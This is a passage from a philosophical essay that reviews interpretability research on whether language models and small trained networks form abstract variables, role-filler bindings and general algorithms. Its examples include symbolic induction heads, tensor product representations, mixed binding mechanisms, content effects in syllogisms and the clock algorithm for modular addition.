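Llama also went through the three stages on two harder tasks, one with sequences of letters and one with synonyms and antonyms, but often with different heads. Symbol abstraction heads' scores on one task correlated only weakly with their scores on another, at 0.08 to 0.20. Among symbolic induction heads, the scores for synonyms and for antonyms were negatively correlated. Llama therefore seems to have several mechanisms with the same three-stage structure, each of which abstracts over the items in its own kind of problem, a little like the program with separate subtraction routines for pencils and chickens.

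Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the three stages in three model families and found them already working when the models still couldn't do the task reliably. With one example in the prompt, accuracy rose from 17 to 88 percent when Wessel copied in activations from prompts with more examples. By Millière and Rathkopf's test, the 17 percent score is weak evidence against the models' competence, since the later stages worked once they had better input. With no examples, the same treatment raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent, but the 1 percent score wasn't a failure of reasoning, because nobody could know which pattern to continue.

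### Two networks with the same score

Yang and colleagues could not compare Llama with a copy that does the task equally well without variables. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, made such a comparison possible by training small networks from scratch, most with the same design as GPT-2 Small. Each prompt contained one complete pattern followed by two more items. The prompts used arbitrary tokens, but an equivalent prompt in words might be "lamp coin lamp tree boat", with "tree" as the right answer.

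They measured how far a network relies on abstract variables with what they call the flip rate. Let z be the network's internal state at the third item, which shows whether the pattern is ABA or ABB. Averaging z over 1,000 ABA prompts gives e_A, and averaging it over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens gives e_B. On a new ABA prompt, the researchers then made this replacement at every layer:

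z → z − e_A + e_B

On an ABB prompt they did the opposite. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network gives the other rule's answer after the swap. Because e_A and e_B are averages over many tokens, they contain little that is specific to "lamp" or "coin". The swap should therefore work reliably only if the network marks the role in much the same way for every token and uses that mark to choose its answer.

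Li and Webb then trained some networks on data that let them solve the task without variables. In the most extreme training set, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Suppose "lamp" and "tree" are always A, and "coin" and "boat" are always B. Without comparing any items, the network can learn that the answer is the first of the two new items when the third item is an A-word, and the second new item otherwise.

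Accuracy on prompts like those in training was near its maximum no matter how many tokens the researchers had tied to a role. But the flip rate was 98 percent when no tokens were tied to a role and nearly 0 when all of them were.

They reversed the roles to expose the difference in behaviour. In "coin lamp coin boat tree", the pattern is still ABA, so the answer is "boat". A network that uses the shortcut finds a B-word in third place and answers "tree". With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained on untied tokens did well on the reversed prompts, but networks trained on fully tied tokens failed. With much larger vocabularies, even networks trained on fully tied tokens passed, presumably because comparing two tokens is easier to learn than which group each of thousands of tokens belongs to.

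The two results overlap somewhat because Li and Webb measured flip rates for this test on reversed prompts, according to their appendix. Reversed prompts were a good choice because on ordinary prompts, e_A would also be the average for A-words and e_B the average for B-words, so the swap might flip even a network that only recognised the two groups. But a low flip rate on prompts that a network already gets wrong is weaker evidence than it first seems.

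The vocabulary experiments are harder for a defender of the performance view to answer than the shortcut, which a behavioural test was enough to catch, as it was with BERT. In these experiments no tokens were tied to roles, and the flip rate was 0 percent with 50 tokens, 5 percent with 100 and close to 100 percent with 500 or more. Yet the networks with 100 tokens answered new prompts correctly. Perhaps they had learned separately, for each token, what a repeat of it looks like, much as Evans's first speaker had a separate state for each of 100 sentences. When networks with 100 tokens were trained on ten rules instead of two, the flip rate was 95 percent.

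A low flip rate could also mean that a network stores roles in a form that adding and subtracting averages doesn't change. An appendix lists the networks in the tied-token experiment as also having 100 tokens, but with nothing tied their flip rate was 98 percent, not 5. Training length may explain this discrepancy. Li and Webb say they generally measured flip rates when accuracy first reached 95 percent, and in networks with small vocabularies the rate rose sharply when training continued long after that.

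The number of layers also affected when the flip rate rose. With 50 tokens, a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96 percent by the time its accuracy had settled. A twelve-layer network reached high accuracy much sooner, but its flip rate was still 0 at that point and rose only after about six and a half times as many training steps. So a network can lack variables at one point in training and have them later, with little change in its accuracy.

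### Variables without attention

Attention seems well suited to variables, because a head uses one kind of information to select a position and copies another kind from it. Li and Webb removed features like this from the transformer one at a time, and flip rates stayed at 90 to 100 percent. They then trained a plain multilayer perceptron, a much simpler network without attention, and its flip rate was 100 percent in all five runs, though it took about twice as long to learn the task. When they tied tokens to roles, its flip rate fell much as the transformer's had.

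This fits Marcus's conclusion that networks need variables in some form, but nobody built variables into the perceptron. It formed them because its training was varied enough, whereas Marcus trained his network only on even numbers.

Li and Webb don't know how the perceptron does it, but they know something about how their transformers do, and it differs from Llama's method. The transformers had symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. After processing "lamp coin lamp tree boat", the network represents both "tree" and "boat" at the last position, one in a set of directions reserved for A and the other in a set reserved for B. The following layers rotate these sets or leave them unchanged, depending on the rule, so that the right token ends up in the directions used to produce the output.

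Probes support this account. Li and Webb trained a probe on prompts that followed one rule and tested it on prompts that followed the other. In the first five layers, the probe tracked which token had the role of A or B, whichever rule applied. From the eighth layer on, it tracked which token was the right answer. Llama first computes which role the answer must have and then retrieves the token with that role, whereas the small network already has both candidates available and selects between them.

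### Multiplying words by roles

The patterns have only two roles, A and B, and don't encode who did what to whom, which was what Fodor and Pylyshyn cared about. McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks represent sentences, sums and computer code as fillers bound to roles. They hypothesized that the networks' internal states are close to Smolensky's tensor product representations.

In this scheme, every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind them, you multiply each number in f by each number in r, which is written f ⊗ r. You then add up the results for all the pairs. A matrix W and a vector b stretch, rotate and shift the total until it has the size and form of the network's own states:

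state = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

For example, let "dogs" be (2, 1) and "cats" be (1, 3), and let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, W and b, two sentences with the same words come out like this:

| | Dogs chase cats | Cats chase dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject bound to its role | (2, 2, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 3, 3) |
| Object bound to its role | (1, −1, 3, −3) | (2, −2, 1, −1) |
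| Sum | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

If we only added the two words, both sentences would be (3, 4). The sums in the table differ, and we can recover each word from them. To find the subject of the first sentence, we split its sum into the pairs (3, 1) and (4, −2). We multiply each pair by the subject role, number by number, and add the two products, which gives 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second. We then divide both by 2, because the subject role multiplied by itself in this way gives 2, and get (2, 1), or "dogs". The same steps with the object role give (1, 3), or "cats".

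### Replacing a model's states with a formula

McCoy and colleagues first guess what the roles are. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's states. Finally, they replace the real states with the formula's output and check whether the answers stay the same. The formula is rigid enough that this test can fail if the guess is wrong. In a network that reversed lists of letters, for instance, the formula gave poor results when the roles were positions counted from the left, and nearly perfect ones when they were positions counted from both ends.

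They applied this method to seven language models, starting with the state at the full stop, where a model that reads from left to right has first seen the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that state, then gave it the formula's version of the state instead. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network reconstructed every sentence perfectly from either version. For sentences with more varied grammar, it did better with the formula's versions than with the real states it had been trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 71 percent of these sentences from the real states and 96 percent from the formula's versions.

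McCoy and colleagues think this is because the real states contain a noisy version of a structure that the formula reproduces cleanly. But the roles that worked best for these sentences were positions counted from both ends of the sentence, which did much better than grammatical roles such as subject and object. The state at the full stop therefore seems to record mainly word order, which is a kind of structure, but something else still has to work out from it who did what to whom.

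Reconstructing a sentence from a model's states also doesn't show that the model uses them. The researchers therefore had GPT-OSS do six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what code returns and turning sentences into the passive. They replaced its states at every token and layer of the problem. When the replacements used roles designed for each task, such as "adjective describing the object", the model did almost as well as before. The largest drop was 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

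The roles came from the researchers' analysis of each problem, so this result doesn't explain how GPT-OSS assigns roles to words. A close fit shows only that the formula contains everything the model needs for the task, so the model might make fewer distinctions than the formula does.

### Moving a word to another role

If the states are sums of bound pairs, replacing one pair with another should change the model's output as if the input sentence had changed. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and asked for the present tense. They subtracted the vector for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. The model should then answer as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits of this type worked 98 percent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause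 worked 96 percent of the time, even though the verb in the clause sometimes had to change from singular to plural to agree with its new noun. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90 percent.

When the researchers edited only the states at the word itself, they could still usually replace it with another word, but they were much less successful at changing its role. So GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly in the states at that word, and its role partly in the states of the words that follow.

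A model could also pass these tests by storing "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated units. To rule out this arrangement, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had dismissed, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they might fit it on sentences with "scientist" only in other positions, then test it on sentences with "scientist" as the subject. If the model stored pairs as separate units, the formula could place the withheld pairs correctly only by chance. There are n! ways to arrange n withheld pairs, so with three pairs it would be right one time in six.

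The formula scored well above this level for the full stops in all seven models and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. This result is close to what Evans wanted to know about his speakers. It suggests that these models represent words and roles separately and combine them in a regular way, at least outside arithmetic.

However, the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. The models had presumably encountered them in training, so the result doesn't show that a model can handle a combination that is new to it. In 2020 Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network well-structured states only for the combinations it encounters. If so, a network could have roles and fillers and still fail to generalize systematically.

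The formula may also explain why Dawlah and colleagues' probes for who was acting failed on a pair of professions left out of training. A tensor product has no single direction that means "acting". The two sums in the table differ by (0, 2, 0, −4), which is the difference between the two words multiplied by the difference between the two roles. Another pair of animals would give another direction, so a probe trained on dogs and cats could easily fail on horses and sheep. That failure would be little evidence about whether the model has roles. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula to derive several tools that researchers apply to language models, including linear probes and activation patching.

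### Whether approximate structure is enough

None of these networks is a perfect symbol system. Llama's variables carry traces of their fillers, and one in ten edits failed in GPT-OSS. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that some circuits in language models can be read directly as forms of symbol processing. McCoy and colleagues more cautiously favour Smolensky's limitivism, the view that networks come close to symbol systems without quite implementing them. They add that these departures from symbol systems may be useful, because much of language is a matter of degree.

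Fodor and Pylyshyn could hardly object to imperfection alone, since people's reasoning also depends partly on content. Some edits may have failed because the formula was slightly wrong about the model, so the one-in-ten figure doesn't measure how unsystematic GPT-OSS is. For Llama and its patterns, the variable seems abstract enough, since a probe can read it from entirely new tokens 98 percent of the time.

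A deeper objection is that tensor products don't have the right kind of parts. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, argued against Smolensky that a classical expression such as "A and B" literally contains "A", so "A" is present and can cause things. The vector (3, 1, 4, −2) doesn't contain (2, 1) in that way. The network has only the sum, and on their view the parts we recover from it can't cause anything.

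I don't think this succeeds against the newer evidence.

The edits to GPT-OSS changed one bound pair and left the rest of the sum alone, and the model's answers changed in the way expected from that pair. Similarly, an aeroplane flying north-east has only one velocity, but the northward component explains when it will cross a given latitude, and changing that component changes the time.

Hadley describes another of Fodor and McLaughlin's arguments as resting on a principle of nomological necessity, which requires a theory to explain why systematic thought follows from the laws governing a mind, not just how it could occur. He doubts that any network of the time could have met this standard. Li and Webb's results suggest that the transformer doesn't meet it either, since the same design produced networks with and without variables, depending on the training data. Varied experience might ensure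 systematicity in natural minds, but that would not be the explanation Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted.

As with the original dilemma, this matters much less for deciding whether one particular network has a capacity. Children learn to read only if someone teaches them, but once they have learned, they really can read.

### One description, several mechanisms

Li and Webb's small transformers and Llama both work out a role that doesn't depend on the tokens, then use it to pick the answer. One looks the answer up and the other uses rotation. If both count as following an abstract rule, this looks like multiple realization, because two different algorithms do the same job.

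This case meets most of Polger and Shapiro's conditions. There is good reason to class the networks together by what they do and apart by how they do it. They differ in how they apply the rule, which is part of what makes them rule-followers. The remaining condition is that the difference must exceed the variation already found within the kind. That is hard to judge, because nobody knows which mechanism people use for these patterns or how much it varies among them. Someone could also describe both networks more coarsely, as forming a variable and using it to select a filler, and conclude that they share a single mechanism.

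Tensor products raise the same problem of grain. On simple tasks with letters, McCoy and colleagues found that the formula fitted perceptrons, recurrent networks and transformers almost perfectly, which suggests that very different designs arrive at the same format. But the formula covers many ways to encode structure in vectors, and a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses. Functionalists may be satisfied with this broad similarity, but someone who requires a human-like mechanism will want to know which encoding the brain uses, if any. Researchers have not yet looked for tensor products in brain recordings. People do seem to remember the positions of letters in a word by counting from both ends, as many of these networks do, which hints at a similar encoding.

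These experiments give the integration view the least support. Yang and colleagues tested how the variable A affects the next token, but not whether Llama could use the same A to name the pattern the lines follow or to detect a line that breaks it. The heads that produce A also seem to play little part in other kinds of problem.

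## Binding by several mechanisms at once, and whether a mixture counts

A network that has formed abstract variables, as Llama 3.1 70B seems to have done, may still get many of its answers some other way. Wu and colleagues observed this in a 37.8-million-parameter transformer they trained from scratch to work out the values of variables in short programs.

Each program has sixteen lines that each set a letter to a number or to another letter, and a last line that asks for the value of one letter. A shortened program might have the lines k = 2, j = k, b = j and w = j, and then ask for w. Finding the answer takes three steps, from w to j, from j to k and from k to 2. The line b = j is only a distraction. The longest chains took four steps.

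### A shortcut that stays in use

The network learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned little more than that the answer is always a digit, and it was right about 12 percent of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56 percent because the network had learned two shortcuts: answer with the number on line 1, or with the number on line 2 if there is one. These worked so often because the researchers generated programs in a way that favoured long chains, which usually have to start near the top. In the last phase, accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9 percent.

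Wu and colleagues studied how the finished network did this by changing the number at the start of a chain, running the network again and copying parts of the resulting internal state into the original run. When the answer wasn't on line 1, the number moved along the chain from line to line, mostly through attention heads in the second half of the network. One head contributed to both the second and third steps, so the network seems to reuse an operation. The network also stored letters and numbers in separate parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted 92 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the letter part.

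When the answer was on line 1, though, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in one of the first layers, as it had under the old shortcut. The shortcut for line 2 faded during training, but the one for line 1 never did. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network built its general mechanism on top of the shortcut, and that the general mechanism overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

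This network often uses a shortcut, which is to take the number from line 1. Unlike BERT on its logic puzzles, it has another way to get the answer when the shortcut fails, and its almost perfect score doesn't distinguish between the two. The network doesn't take the number from line 1 when the chain leads somewhere else, so the shortcut works more like a default that the rest of the network can override. This weakens the objection that the network isn't really tracking variables when it uses the shortcut.

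### Who loves pie?

Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie. Who loves pie? Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine language models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions like this. They found three mechanisms:

- Positional: the model registers that "pie" is in the second clause, and retrieves the person from the second clause.
- Lexical: it looks for the clause that contains "pie", whatever its position, and retrieves the person from there.
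- Reflexive: it uses a direct pointer to the word "Ann", which it obtained at an earlier stage by looking up "pie".

On ordinary text, all three lead to Ann. To separate them, the researchers used pairs of texts. The first text in a pair might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second would then be "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. They copied the model's state at the end of the second text, just before it retrieves the answer, into the run on the first.

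| What the model uses from the copied state | Its answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| Nothing | tea |
| The position (second clause) | jam |
| The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| The pointer (to "pie") | pie |

The result in the last row could also occur if the copied state already contained the answer itself. To test this, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loves cod, a word that doesn't occur in the first. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the state from the same layer, but it did when they copied it from the next layer. So the earlier state held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

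The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models read from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the state at "Ann" can't contain anything about pie, so a model can't find Ann by searching the names for one linked to pie. This problem doesn't arise when the question asks for the last item in a clause, and the models then rely mainly on the lexical mechanism.

With twenty clauses, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of what Gemma 2 2B did, and many of the model's other answers came from clauses close to the indicated position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare this to the way people remember the start and end of a list best. They then combined the three mechanisms in one formula, which gives each clause i a score:

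score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · 1[i = l] + w₃ · 1[i = r]

Here p, l and r are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on p, and it is wider when p is in the middle of the list. Each term in square brackets adds a bonus to exactly one clause. After fitting the weights, the researchers compared the formula's probabilities with the model's own under such interventions. The average similarity was 95 percent, which measures how well the two sets of probabilities match, not how many answers were right. A formula that used only the exact position reached 44 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent reached by treating every clause as equally likely.

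This mixture seems much less of a problem than the one in Wu and colleagues' network. All three mechanisms use the way the text links one item to another, not what people called Ann tend to eat. They also fail in different places, so together they bind better than any of them would alone. If two systems can have the same capacity through different algorithms, one system that combines three algorithms can probably have it too.

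Beckmann and Queloz recount that Claude 3.5 also uses several mechanisms at once to add 36 and 59. One estimates that the total is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and a third computes that its last two digits are 95. The estimate and the last digit each supply information that the other lacks.

### Apples, pilots and institutions

Mechanisms that respond to what a sentence is about are more worrying, because they can give the wrong answer to a question of logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Medium that complete syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. They began with letters, so that factual knowledge couldn't help. After "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the model should rank C above B.

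Some heads push the model towards B, because B followed "All A are" earlier in the text. Others detect that B has occurred twice. Another head then suppresses B, and later heads copy C to the end. The circuit corrects an initial mistake, and Kim and colleagues point out that a human expert would apply a rule of inference instead. When they replaced the output of all heads outside the circuit with an average, the circuit still did as well as the whole model.

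This circuit resembles the one that finds Mary by discarding John, which Grzankowski considered dumb, and it may have a similar weakness. In "All A are B. All C are B", the letter B also occurs twice, but nothing follows about whether all A are C. A circuit that only suppressed the repeated letter would answer C anyway. Kim and colleagues tested only fifteen valid forms of syllogism, so we can't tell from their results whether this circuit would make that mistake.

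Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The model still needed the circuit. On its own, the circuit did well when the premises were true, but it could not match the whole model when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." They take this as a sign that beliefs acquired in training contaminate the reasoning through other heads. I find that hard to reconcile with the result. If the other heads only interfered with the reasoning, removing them should have improved performance on false premises, but it made performance worse.

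Another experiment gives better evidence that content matters. The first term, "pilots", doesn't affect whether the answer should be "people" or "blond". Replacing one letter with another there made almost no difference on average, but replacing one word with another noticeably weakened the model's preference for the right answer.

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters judged whether syllogisms were valid. Some valid syllogisms were implausible, such as "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." Some invalid ones were plausible, such as "All apples are edible fruits. All apples are fruits. All edible fruits are fruits." Each model's content effect was the average of two differences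 in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. The effect ranged from 5 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 44 in Llama 3.2 1B.

Probes could read both validity and plausibility from the models' internal states, most clearly about three-quarters of the way through the models. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers estimated whether an argument was valid by comparing the model's state with stored states from arguments they had labelled. They then pushed the state in the direction that helps with valid arguments or the one that helps with invalid ones. Accuracy rose from 78 to 93 percent, and the content effect fell from 17.5 to 4 points.

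So the model's states apparently contain more information about validity than its answers reflect. It is hard to tell how much more, because the comparison with labelled examples may itself have computed part of the validity judgement, much as a flexible enough mapping can perform the computation it is supposed to find. Beckmann and Queloz cite these two studies as evidence of a formal circuit that content-based mechanisms override. But Valentino and colleagues didn't identify a circuit, and Kim and colleagues' circuit performed no better without competition from those mechanisms.

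### Names replaced by placeholders

If a model's answers depend on structure, it shouldn't matter whether a question is about smoking and cancer or about X₁ and X₂. Yu and Zhou (2026) tested this on fourteen openly available models in *Caliper*. Each question in their main test, CLadder, gives the relevant probabilities and asks, for example, whether one thing makes another more likely. On questions about the effects of interventions, replacing the names with symbols lowered average accuracy from 62 to 54 percent in the five smaller models and from 64 to 57 percent in the nine larger ones. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

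Among the smaller models, accuracy dropped most on topics about which people have strong expectations. It fell 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on smoking, but rose 9 on water. This suggests that the models had been relying partly on what they already associated with the names.

The replacements weren't always consistent, however. In one question about whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring, "drinking" became X₂, but the premises still described people who "drink coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge that some questions became slightly ungrammatical, but this one also lost the link between "X₂ coffee" and "drink coffee", which the answer depends on.

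On a test of commonsense counterfactuals, the larger models' scores fell much further, from 92 to 62 percent. But on this test the researchers replaced every noun with a symbol, and common sense is mostly knowledge about the things nouns refer to. A person would also struggle to say what would have happened if X₁ had not touched X₂.

These models also had to answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, lost only 3 points on the CLadder questions, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. The placeholder results are therefore good evidence that names influence quick answers, but much weaker evidence that the models lack a structured way of reaching those answers.

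Yu (2026), in *Vernier*, asked whether the questions with placeholders lack something the models need or whether the models fail to use what is there. In one experiment, Yu copied Qwen2.5-7B's state at the last token from the question with names into the run with placeholders. The model then gave the same answer as it had with names 97 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent when the state came from an unrelated question. This shows where the answer is held, but it shows little about what the model had worked out from the placeholders, because the copied state came from the run with names.

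Yu also trained the model on both versions of other questions. Accuracy on the placeholder version rose from 55 to 89 percent, and Yu concludes that the models had been misreading information they already had. But accuracy with names also rose, from 63 to 87 percent, so the training may have taught the model to answer these questions. On the commonsense test, which it was not trained on, the gap between the two versions shrank only from 34 to 25 points.

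### Sorting a model's weights by how widely it uses them

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) separated kinds of processing without tracing any circuit. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. If shifting some of the model's weights in a certain direction makes the loss rise steeply, the loss has high curvature in that direction.

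Suppose the model uses one direction only to recite a particular poem. Changing that direction ruins the recitation but hardly affects anything else, so its curvature is low when averaged over a large amount of text. A direction the model uses for many different texts has high average curvature. The researchers removed the directions with low average curvature from the feed-forward parts of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and tested the model again.

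| Task | Score after removal, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text to consult | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one problem about sheep in three cities, the model used exactly the same words before and after the removal to work out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model then added these up to 260, and the altered model added them up to 220.

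Curvature measures how widely the model uses something, so the table isn't a ranking from real reasoning down to mere memory. A perfectly general method of adding would have low average curvature if the model used it only for sums. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its arithmetic or needed specialised directions to calculate precisely. Beckmann and Queloz treat the study as systematic evidence that models are mixtures. The study shows that different tasks depend on different parts of the weights, but not that several mechanisms compete to produce a single answer.

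### Existing, deciding and overriding

Suppose a model has a structured mechanism for some task and other mechanisms that ignore structure. Before crediting the model with the capacity, we could require that the structured mechanism exists, that it usually determines the answer, or that it can override the others when they produce different answers.

The mere existence of a structured mechanism seems too weak a standard. People attribute capacities to explain performance, and a mechanism that never affects the output doesn't explain any. Still, someone could use Millière and Rathkopf's test to argue that the other mechanisms interfere from outside, as memorised answers did with the general method in the network that learned clock arithmetic. That defence works only if there is evidence that the structured mechanism would do better without the interference. For GPT-2 Medium's syllogisms with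 false premises, the evidence suggests that it wouldn't.

Requiring the structured mechanism to determine most answers has the opposite problem, because the result depends on which questions you ask. In Wu and colleagues' network, the shortcut would supply most answers if you tested only programs with the answer on line 1, and the general mechanism would supply most if you tested only the others. The network is the same in both tests, so its capacities must be too. And when Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three mechanisms all give the answer "Ann", there may be no fact about which one determined it.

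The override standard better fits what a capacity is supposed to be. If the structured mechanism overrides the shortcut whenever the shortcut would go wrong, you can rely on the system in untested cases, no matter how often the shortcut supplies the answer. Wu and colleagues' network meets this standard for programs like those it was trained on.

This standard is slightly stricter than getting the right answers, though a defender of the performance view might say the two are the same. A second shortcut could also correct the first, but both would then fail together on some new kind of question. Applying the standard requires test cases in which the mechanisms disagree, and an ordinary benchmark may contain very few.

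Overriding comes in degrees. Qwen 2.5 7B judged 89 percent of the syllogisms correctly, with a small content effect, while Llama 3.2 1B managed 58 percent, with a very large one. Any exact threshold between them would be arbitrary, but it seems reasonable to say that Qwen can largely set plausibility aside and Llama mostly can't. When the mechanisms complement each other, as in retrieval and addition, there may be no shortcut to override. In that case, it makes more sense to ask whether the whole mixture follows the structure of the problem.

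### Whether people are any different

Beckmann and Queloz call a language model "a motley mix of mechanisms". They compare its output to the verdict of a very large committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model forms, and these run in parallel with no apparent central control. Bad circuits may therefore override good ones. Even when a model does well on a wide range of questions, you can't tell whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts.

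They don't conclude that models understand nothing. Their point is that success justifies less trust in a model than it would in a person.

But people also rely on a mixture of mechanisms. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and language models on three kinds of problem. Both did well on simple inferences, whatever the content. They did worse on syllogisms, and were more accurate when the content supported the logic. They did worst on the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards you need to turn over to check a rule, and content made a large difference there as well.

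Beckmann and Queloz anticipate this reply and answer that people can notice when a heuristic misleads them, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

This is a fair description of people at their best, but the studies of models mostly tested quick answers, and people who have to judge a syllogism quickly don't look for unifying principles either. A system can also override a shortcut without noticing anything. Wu and colleagues' network overrides its shortcut, and there is no sign that it represents it as a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz want a more general ability to recognise an unreliable way of thinking and guard against it elsewhere. That is closer to the integration view, since the system would have to use information about its own reasoning in many different tasks.

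One way to compare people and models would be to give both the same arguments, first with no time to think and then with plenty, or with room to write out their working. If the content effect shrinks much more in people, Beckmann and Queloz are right about the difference. Valentino and colleagues cite earlier work in which written reasoning made models more accurate but didn't remove the bias completely. People would need the same test, because their bias may not disappear completely either.

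It would also help to see whether a correction carries over to other problems. Someone who realises that a believable conclusion about apples misled them can be more careful with an argument about pilots. When Valentino and colleagues applied a correction derived from syllogisms to a different test of deduction, accuracy rose from 50 to 54 percent in Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62 to 52 percent in Gemma 2 9B. But the researchers imposed this correction from outside, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn to make it itself.

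Researchers could go further with a model by removing information about plausibility from its internal states. If its judgements of validity improved, that would be good evidence that it has a formal ability that its beliefs obstruct. If they got worse, content would seem to be part of how the model reasons, as it may well be in people.

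## Whether an unfamiliar algorithm can have a human-defined capacity

People also mix logic with prejudice, but some networks get their answers by methods that hardly anyone would think of using. The best understood of these is the clock-arithmetic network that replaced its memorised answers with a general method.

### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so totals start again from 0 when they reach 113. To work out 55 + 71, a person would add to get 126, then subtract 113 to get 13.

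The network's method can be pictured on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 lies about 175.2 degrees clockwise from the top and 71 lies about 226.2 degrees. Adding the angles gives 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. Going past the top has the same effect as subtracting 113, so the network never computes the ordinary sum, 126.

The network stores each point's coordinates, not its angle, so it has to combine them with a rule from school trigonometry. If w is the angle of one step, then

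cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and a similar rule gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single circle doesn't separate the answers well. On the 113-hour clock, 12 and 14 lie only about 3 degrees from 13, so they score 0.998. The trained network uses five circles, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 hours. With steps of 14, the scores of 12 and 14 fall to 0.71. But eight such steps come to 112 hours, almost a full turn, so 5 and 21 score 0.998. Because each circle gives high scores to different wrong answers, adding the scores from all five separates 13 from the rest.

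| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Score with steps of 14 | Total over all five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 12 or 14 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 5 or 21 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 29 or 110 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

These totals weight the circles equally, which the real network does only roughly. With equal weights, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 29 and 110.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any of the five made its predictions much worse, while keeping only the five improved them and cut the loss by 70 percent.

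### What the circuit has that a table lacks

In Marr's terms, the person and the network compute the same function by different algorithms in different materials. But a table of answers would also compute this function, and it would give the same answer as the finished network to every question. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so unlike Block's machine, the table would fit on an ordinary computer.

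One difference between the network and a lookup table is how they could have got their answers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,800, and it then answered nearly all the others correctly. A table made from the same pairs would have no answers for the rest.

The network and the table would also respond differently to the changes Evans imagined making to a speaker. The network uses a single representation of 55 in all 225 questions that contain 55. Replacing it with the representation of 56 should change all those answers together, whereas changing them in the table would mean editing 225 separate entries. So the network abstracts over content, as the structure view requires, and fits the middle of the three descriptions of adding.

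However, its range is very narrow. The number 113 is built into the size of the circles rather than supplied as an input, so the network would need new training to add modulo 114. A person who can add modulo 113 could do that immediately. The network also has no other processes that could use its totals, so it fails the integration view's test completely.

It seems fair to say that this network can add modulo 113, but misleading to say that it can add, because it can do so little else. It would be just as misleading to say that an equally narrow network can add, even if it carried digits exactly as people do.

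### Clocks and pizzas

The method may not be that unfamiliar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. People do something similar when they picture the hour hand to work out when a meeting will end. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues therefore call it the clock algorithm. They found that slightly different networks, trained to add modulo 59, seemed to use another method, which they called the pizza algorithm.

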